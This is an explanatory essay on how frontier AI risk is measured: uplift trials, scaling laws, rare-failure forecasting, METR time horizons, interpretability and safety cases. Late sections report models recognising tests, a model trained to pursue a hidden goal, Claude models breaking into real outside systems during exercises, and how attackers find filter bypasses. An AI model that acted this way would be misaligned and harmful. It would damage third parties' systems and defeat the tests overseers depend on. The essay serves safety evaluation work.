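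Eight days after Hong and colleagues, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

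Both studies may be right, because a novice can copy a correct answer without being able to carry it out in the laboratory. The computer tasks resemble a blood test in a drug trial, while the laboratory tasks are closer to the patient's recovery. Computer tasks are quicker and detect smaller effects, but someone has to show that they predict laboratory performance, and in mid-2025 they did not predict it well.

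### Developers' own trials

AI developers mostly run trials as written exercises. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran on a model before release, with help from the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The 527 participants had a little relevant education, such as one college course, and wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

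For each type of material, one group of about 45 people had only the internet and another had the model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to. Amazon had decided in advance to count an improvement only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10 percent of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people used the model from the start and when they used it for revision.

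Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon added training data and updated its content filters to reduce the help the model gave, then retested it and found it no longer crossed the thresholds.

Unlike Active Site's trial, this one tested a single model and set in advance how large an effect would matter. But Amazon reports in the main text only that it tried to balance the groups by their experience with language models, not that it assigned people at random. No one carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' estimates of what would have happened.

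Amazon's rule also makes uplift hard to find. Because the researchers compared many scores, they raised the bar for statistical significance, as a drug regulator would want from a company that measured many outcomes. The higher bar makes a drug trial stricter, because a useless drug is less likely to pass, but it makes a trial meant to show that a model is safe more lenient, because real uplift is easier to miss.

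If the model improves a score by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, a trial comparing 45 people with the model to 90 without it has about a 78 percent chance of detecting the improvement when the researchers look at one score, but only about 39 percent when they correct for 20 scores. Requiring the effect to appear in two separate comparisons lowers the chance again. If a regulator put the burden of proof on the developer, Amazon would instead have to show that any improvement was smaller than 10 percent of the scale, and a small or noisy trial would count against the company.

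Other developers have run much smaller trials. In one 2025 trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some groups could use a version of its model without safeguards and others could not, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. A trial with groups of ten can reliably detect only a gap of more than one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the top sixth.

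Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who had an early version of the company's Beam model with a control group of novices who had Kimi K3, a rival model that people could already use. Because everyone had a model, Reflection was able to hide which one each participant was using, which is impossible when the control group has only the internet. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial involved no laboratory work.

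Comparing a new model with a rival shows whether it adds to the existing danger, but a model that adds none may still be dangerous. A series of such comparisons could also miss a gradual increase in danger, much as accuracy can decline unnoticed across a chain of medical devices, each compared with an earlier one.

### What the trials leave out

Even a perfect version of Active Site's trial would have fallen well short of testing the real danger. The participants' work was easier than an attacker's because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But an attacker might spend years on the work or build special tools around the model, and could be far better at getting useful answers from it. Four in ten of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone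 wrong. These differences bias the results in both directions, and the trial cannot show which bias is larger.

Novices are also only one kind of attacker. A trained biologist is more likely to notice a model's mistakes and knows what to ask next, so the same model could help a biologist more. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with AI than with the internet alone, though graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial of laboratory work. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

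Trial results also lag behind new models. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was under way, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a model released that September judges that the model could meaningfully help people with only basic technical training. The version for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology. A developer that had relied on the 2025 trial to justify omitting such safeguards would have been using evidence about different models.

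METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check how far quicker tests can be trusted in between. This approach would work only if a developer could tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

The most serious limit is ethical. Researchers can give patients a drug and see whether they recover, but they cannot ask volunteers to try to make a dangerous virus. The FDA has a similar problem with treatments for anthrax or nerve gas, because it would be unethical to expose volunteers to either one. Since 2002 it has been able to approve such drugs based on controlled animal studies, if scientists understand how the harmful agent and the drug work and the animals' response is a good guide to how humans will respond.

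In an uplift trial, harmless laboratory tasks stand in for dangerous ones, as animals stand in for people in drug testing. But we have no well-tested reason to think that success at the harmless tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones, or that more success would mean more attacks. The best available substitute is opinion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They may be right, but they had overestimated how many novices would finish the trial.

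### Carpenter, Ezell and Salvador on approval

The problems with these trials matter to the wider debate over whether the government should approve frontier models before release, as it does drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide what the company may do next. They argue that this system works for drugs because drugs meet conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet.

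A drug is a particular molecule, but both developers and customers can modify an AI model, and each change may alter the risk. So a regulator cannot easily tell whether evidence about one version applies to another, or combine reports from different users.

Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to the harms. Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver and how to measure the damage. But some harms that people fear from AI have never happened, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Tests mostly cover dangers their designers have thought of. For example, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, but none assumed a severe enough fall in house prices.

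Their third concern is that the risks can spread beyond a model's users and across borders, so one country's strict rules offer limited protection if another's are lax.

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) argues for an approval system modeled on the certification of new aircraft types. A developer would need permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions for its release.

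This is a good answer to the problem of defining the product, at least while the developer keeps control of the model. The approval would cover one model under stated conditions, and Amazon's trial suggests this is practical, since the company tested a particular model, changed it and tested it again. Keeping the evidence current is still difficult. The mistakes Rodriguez and colleagues found disappeared within about a year, so an approval based on the 2025 trial could not have carried over to the next generation of models.

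Salvador says less about deep uncertainty, and lists writing a complete set of requirements and finding a reliable experiment for each among the main challenges. The trials show that researchers can test one specific fear in an experiment. They also show how little anyone knew even about that fear, since the planners expected almost three times as many people in the internet group to succeed as actually did.

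The spread of harm is the hardest of the three problems for a trial to address. Salvador would require developers to guard their models against theft from the start of training, which closes off one route. But when a single success could start an epidemic, very small probabilities matter. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If a model doubles each person's chance, the chance of at least one success rises to about 18 percent. By the formula above, a trial would need about 325,000 people in each group to detect that doubling. Uplift trials can therefore measure help only on tasks that a fair number of novices can complete, and someone must then use those results to infer how much a model raises the risk of the rare event.

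The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology, and that better testing could make approval workable for AI too. Salvador's most urgent recommendations include improving evaluations now so that approval can work later.

They differ more on how long it is safe to wait. Drug law often advanced after disasters. Salvador recounts that more than 100 people died in 1937 from a medicine that its maker had tested only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that Congress required evidence of safety the following year. Carpenter and Ezell, who favour learning by experience, concede that this approach could fail with AI if the worst harms come early and are hard to recover from.

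## Forecasts of AI behaviour: whether AI has anything like a validated model

An uplift trial measures how much the tested models helped the participants with the tested tasks. If an AI developer had a method as well validated as the computer codes used to simulate nuclear reactors, it could make claims about conditions it has not tested, such as a billion conversations with the public.

Researchers have tried to use a model's size to predict its general performance, a small sample to predict its rare failures, and past trends to predict the abilities of future models. None of these methods is yet as trustworthy as a reactor code, though OpenAI has come fairly close for common kinds of misbehaviour. To earn similar trust, forecasters should record their predictions before they see the results, let independent people check them, and state the range of conditions over which the method works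 and how large its errors are.

### Scaling laws

In training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

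L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The researchers estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

DeepMind had already trained a model with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for that model, and 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes a similar amount of computing. DeepMind built the smaller model, and it did better than the larger one on most tests. This was an extrapolation, because the largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters.

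Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI checked the formula in 2024 by reconstructing DeepMind's data from its charts. They found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. They also found that the stated margins of error were so small that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected formula still supported training smaller models on more data.

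Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Developers therefore come close to meeting all four demands when they predict loss, as long as they don't change the type of model or data too much.

Loss is a poor measure of danger because it is an average over all kinds of text. If one token in a million concerned growing viruses, and the loss on those tokens fell by a whole unit, the overall loss would fall by only 0.000001, which is too little to notice.

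A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can also make it much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about 0.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task about 60 percent of the time. To forecast this jump, a developer would have to know the task's steps and how reliable the model will be at each.

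After a model has learned to predict text, developers also train it further and give it tools and time to reason. Two products built on the same model, with the same original loss, can therefore differ greatly in what they can do and what they refuse to do. Some reactor codes had a milder form of this problem, since they predicted pressure better than cladding temperature.

### From thousands of queries to millions

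A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to use the smaller set to predict rare behaviours in the larger one. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

The method relies on models choosing words partly at random. A query that normally gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. Researchers can often calculate this probability, p, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear, so they can measure how close the model came to failing even when a test produces no failures.

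They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the points will often lie near a straight line. They extend this line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries. Because the score uses a double logarithm, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln(1/p) for the riskiest query by the same factor.

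Suppose a developer tests 5,000 queries. The tenth riskiest, which represents the top 1 in 500, has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer. The riskiest, which represents the top 1 in 5,000, has a 1 in 10⁵ chance. This tenfold step cuts the exponent by a sixth, from 6 to 5. Going from 5,000 queries to five million takes three more tenfold steps. If each step also cuts the exponent by a sixth, it falls to 5 × (5/6)³, or about 2.9, so the riskiest of five million queries should have about a 1 in 780 chance of producing a harmful answer.

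The slightly less risky queries also matter. On the same line, the worst query has only a 0.13 percent chance of producing a harmful answer when asked once, but the 10,000 riskiest of the five million queries, asked once each, have about a 6 percent chance of producing at least one.

This forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the riskiest test query had a 1 in 50,000 chance instead of 1 in 100,000, the forecast would be about 1 in 180. If it had a 1 in 200,000 chance, the forecast would be about 1 in 4,500. Fitting the line to ten queries instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but ten is still a small sample.

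Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tested, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. In the example, an error of that size would mean the true figure was 1 in 16 or 1 in 39,000.

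Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, although it could give the same instructions in many ways. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. They did not address what happens when users start asking different things.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts for the worst prompt were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, a set only eight times as large, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

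Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the line may bend beyond the test data, or the sample may lack a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a new trick that defeats the model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none of them, and the results on the other prompts may not reveal that the trick exists. No formula can fix that, so they suggest training the model so that its worst scores lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecasts' squared error to about a third while barely changing the model. But they warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

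Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a query. They make an unsafe version of the model, collect harmful answers from it, and weight each answer according to how likely the original model was to write it. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as querying the original model repeatedly. They also found that innocently rewording a query could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a test of one wording is a poor guide to the others.

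Even a precise probability needs a precise description of the queries it covers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts by a fixed random process and estimate how often those prompts make a model write at excessive length. They warn that their figures allow fair comparisons between models but do not estimate how often this happens in real use.

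### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI avoids some of this difficulty by starting with real conversations that people had with an older model. It removes the last answer from each conversation, has the new model write another, and counts how often the new answers contain each kind of misbehaviour (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

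OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The researchers froze these forecasts before they looked at the results from real use, though they had updated their method after the model's release. Across several models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

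The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but they found it in 35.2. By replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, they traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tracing errors this way is good practice because it shows which part of the method needs fixing.

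Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But for misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy matters more, they beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. A regulator should insist on this kind of comparison, since a forecast can have a small error just because the rate hardly changed.

OpenAI says the method cannot measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. A service that handled a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

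Another weakness is that OpenAI used the same AI graders before and after release. If the graders overlook a subtle form of deception, they will overlook it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. Independent checks are also hard because the conversations are private. When Williams and colleagues instead used public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outsiders could therefore still do a rough check.

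### How long a task can a model finish?

Replaying conversations requires a finished model. To forecast what later models will be able to do, many people use a trend that METR discovered. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They describe a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself may work much faster.

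METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ).

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If k is 0.6, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 1.2 hours.

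A safety claim usually depends on the other end of the curve, where the model almost always fails. With the same numbers, the chance of success falls to 1 percent only for tasks of about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Nobody should rely on this figure, because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours and the figure comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

Even the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. METR repeatedly redraws its tasks at random and refits the curve, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. It also describes a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent estimates by less.

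The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The new collection had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

METR publishes its data, so others can check its analysis. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady trend in time horizons may not mean steady progress in ability.

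#### What forecasters expected in 2025

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling at that rate would have given about 3 hours by February 2026, below the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. They had also noted that progress might have sped up since 2024, and doubling every four months would have given about 7 hours. Horizons kept growing, as the trend implied, but the forecast depended heavily on which years a forecaster used.

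Other forecasters expected too much. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, with events up to the end of that year. It finds that the 80 percent time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on the scenario's published graph. But the graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind it. The forecast was therefore either far too fast or almost exactly right, depending on whether it is judged by the graph or the model. Drug companies have to choose a trial's main analysis in advance to prevent this kind of ambiguity.

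In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months she raised this to more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In August she scored her forecasts about games, mathematics and other tasks, and judged that models were reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

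METR may be unable to settle the question of the 2026 time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had by then reached the top of the range, and that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The situation is comparable to a reactor operating outside the conditions for which anyone has data.

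Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks. METR found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length, so a horizon for programming can't be converted into one for laboratory biology. Time horizons also don't measure whether a model would choose to do something harmful. They give regulators good reason to expect stronger models soon and to schedule new tests, but they are poor evidence that a particular model is safe.

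### Looking inside the model

People trust a reactor simulation code for conditions between and slightly beyond those it was tested on partly because they understand the physics. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside an AI model, could in principle provide a similar understanding of how the model produces its behaviour.

Interpretability research has had some successes. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated internal features associated with Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story about how the model works, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they expected. But their method gave a satisfying explanation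 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Anthropic also ran a blind test that year in which four teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result supports giving inspectors more access, but the successes weren't due to interpretability alone, because searching the training data also helped.

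Researchers can also use what they learn to improve other tests. Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models by comparing internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding the difference back in. They could then find rare harmful answers without fully explaining why the model wrote them. But more complicated tools aren't always better. A DeepMind team reported in 2025 that a popular interpretability technique was worse than a simple statistical classifier at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

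The main limitation is that finding one mechanism does not rule out others. If researchers find and disable the features a model uses to deceive people in one setting, it may still deceive them using a different mechanism in another. Researchers also cannot calculate a failure rate from a partial explanation, and the next model may work differently.

For now, interpretability is best used as confirmatory evidence is used in drug law. Suppose a developer's replayed conversations suggest that a new model rarely lies about its work. Researchers could identify the features that seem to control such lies, write down which untested prompts should activate them, and run those prompts. If the predictions came true, the developer would have a better reason to trust the low rate on conversations it had not replayed. If they failed, the developer would know it did not understand the behaviour well enough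 to extrapolate.

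## A developer's safety argument and its outside review

No single trial or forecast can show that an AI model is safe enough to release. A developer has to combine many pieces of evidence and explain why together they support that conclusion. Engineers call such an explanation a safety case.

### From claim to evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is what the developer has to show, for example that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Reviewers should presume that the model is unsafe until the argument convinces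 them otherwise, so the developer has the burden of proof.

Nobody could confirm a figure like 1 in 10 million by watching the model, because the rule of three would require 30 million years without a disaster. The developer therefore has to argue indirectly. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model lacks an ability the harm requires and so could not cause the harm even if it tried.

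Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model could not break into a hospital's network and shut it down, even for a criminal who asked it to. The argument needs at least five premises:

| Premise | Evidence | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|
| Every such attack requires one of a few listed abilities, such as finding an unknown software flaw | Experts' analysis of past attacks | There may be a route that nobody listed |
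| The test tasks are no harder than a real attack | Comparison with real networks | Some hospitals may have weaker defences than the test network |
| The model fails the tasks | A capability evaluation | A few attempts may fail by bad luck |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | A record of their elicitation, and a second team's attempt | Better tools or more time might have worked |
| Customers will get nothing more capable than the tested model | The release plan and rules for retesting | Updates and new tools may add abilities |

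A test score directly supports only the premise that the model fails the tasks. If the developer is 95 percent sure of each of the five premises and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 77 percent sure that all five are true. If one premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is harmless, though the model might still be.

Even a much better argument would not meet the objective of 1 in 10 million. Suppose the argument is 99 percent likely to be sound, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the disaster if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then at least 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the objective. A developer that promises a tiny risk therefore has to be almost certain of its reasoning, or have other protections in case the reasoning fails.

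Once the model passes the capability tests, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to help a criminal. The developer must instead argue that its safeguards would stop the criminal, which a safeguard evaluation can support, or that the model would refuse to help, which requires a propensity evaluation.

### Criticism from safety engineers

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and some specialists think AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers normally start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because nobody found a problem in tests. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of decisions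 engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step.

Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. In the hospital example, this would mean going straight from the failed tasks to the conclusion and skipping the other four premises. The result may be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny.

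AI researchers Buhl and colleagues had already conceded some of this, noting that developers in some fields write the case before they build the system, and that safety cases might also inform a decision to start training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different complaint. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than on making a case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

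Evidence from development would help most when the developer can predict what a training decision will do. If it left virology papers out of the training data, it would have reason to expect the model to be bad at virology, and could test this. Few training decisions have such predictable effects, so an AI developer will probably gain less from this kind of evidence than an engine maker does. Buhl and colleagues report that, in industries that already use safety cases, most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are.

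### Tests that understate the danger

Weak elicitation is the most direct threat to an inability argument. Suppose a model can find a way into a network in 1 of every 100 attempts. Testers who let it try 10 times have about a 90 percent chance of seeing only failures, but a criminal who lets it try 500 times has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success.

How to count repeated tries depends on the claim. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of 500 questions correctly on a single try, missing 15. When testers repeat and reword the questions, it answers only 86 percent correctly every time, so it is unreliable on the other 70.

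A developer that relies on the model to screen dangerous requests should use the lower figure, because the screen has to work every time. For an inability argument, even the higher figure may understate the danger, because a criminal with unlimited tries needs to succeed only once.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 36 tests of what models can do and 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This makes it more plausible that models behave differently as a result, and that they can tell a test from real work, but the study does not show either.

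If models can recognise tests, the results could greatly understate how often they cause harm. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100 real tasks, never does so in a test it recognises, and recognises 90 percent of tests. The testers will measure a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too low, and running more tests won't correct the error.

Unrepresentative test tasks can cause a similar error without any change in the model's behaviour. Suppose a programming agent wrongly deletes files in 1 of 10,000 short tasks but in 1 of 100 day-long ones. If 99 percent of the tests are short, the measured rate is about 1 in 5,000. If half of customers' tasks take a day, the real rate is about 1 in 200.

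Even good evidence goes out of date when the developer updates the model or adds tools. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case include a buffer for improvements in tools and prompting, such as a year's expected progress, and that the developer write a new case once improvements exceed it. If improvements arrive twice as fast as expected, a one-year buffer lasts six months.

Safeguards can have gaps that their test results do not reveal. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had failed to notice the gap for eleven months. A classifier's test score is evidence only about the conversations it screens.

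### People who search for weaknesses

If a filter stops all of 3,000 dangerous requests picked at random, it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind. This result does not limit how often the filter will fail against people who look for its weaknesses. If one wording in a million gets past the filter, the 3,000 tests have about a 0.3 percent chance of including such a wording. An attacker who learns from each refusal may find one in far fewer than a million tries. The attacker can then reuse it and share it with others, and the filter will fail each time any of them uses it.

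A developer can instead claim that finding a weakness takes at least a certain amount of effort. Suppose skilled testers search for 1,000 hours and find nothing. If they are equally likely to find a weakness in any hour and need H hours on average, the chance of finding nothing is e^(−1000/H). This chance is 5 percent when H is about 333, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that finding a weakness takes more than 333 hours on average.

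That may be enough to deter one criminal. But if 10,000 equally skilled people each searched for an hour, and finding a weakness took 333 hours on average, they would find about 30. The developer would also have to show that its testers were as good as the attackers, which is difficult when it does not know who the attackers are.

### Four simulations that were real

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during four of its own security exercises (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in the released versions.

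These incidents are stronger evidence of the models' abilities than an ordinary test because the targets were real. They are less clear evidence of the models' tendencies, because the exercises called for breaking into computers and a model that believed its instructions had no reason to think it was harming anyone. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

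Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had reported both in earlier models, so the false instructions alone are less likely to explain what happened. In a separate British government test, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain the unauthorised actions it took there.

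Telling a model that its surroundings are simulated makes both good and bad test results harder to interpret, because a model that attacks may have believed the testers, and one that holds back may have done so for a reason that would not apply in real work. Researchers could separate these explanations with a controlled experiment on a sealed network. They would repeat the same task many times, telling the model in some runs that the targets were simulated and in others that they were real, and vary the number of clues that contradicted the instructions. If the model kept attacking as the clues accumulated, that would be better evidence of recklessness than four accidents.

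Four incidents also don't give a failure rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of test runs) in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission, which led it to the fourth incident, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so the outside review improved the evidence before the review was complete.

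Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incident as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate, because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to break into anything real.

The larger scan found all four known incidents again. But a scan that catches only 47 percent of incidents would find four out of four about 5 percent of the time, so the result does not rule out the possibility that the scan misses about half. If there had been ten further incidents, even such a scan would almost certainly have caught at least one. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Anthropic has not missed many incidents, but less reasonable to believe that it has missed none.

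### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a much larger safety argument than the hospital example. The 186-page report covers February to July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is).

One of the misalignment argument's eight main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each line of evidence makes such a misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

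Whether four such judgements together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose the chance of misalignment was 50 percent before any evidence. Alone, two of the lines of evidence would each reduce it to 15 percent, and the other two would each reduce it to 30 percent. If all four are independent, together they reduce it to about 0.6 percent. But if earlier models had a fault that current methods cannot detect, Anthropic's good experience with them would mean little, and the new tests would probably miss the fault too. In the worst case, the four together are hardly better than the best one alone, and the chance stays near 15 percent. The geologists at North Anna had some independent evidence, because one of their dating methods relied on different physics.

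The August report partly addresses the safety engineers' criticism, because it uses evidence about training and covers harm from models that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It added Claude's review of the argument, which may have caught some mistakes but is hardly independent, since the report is about Claude models.

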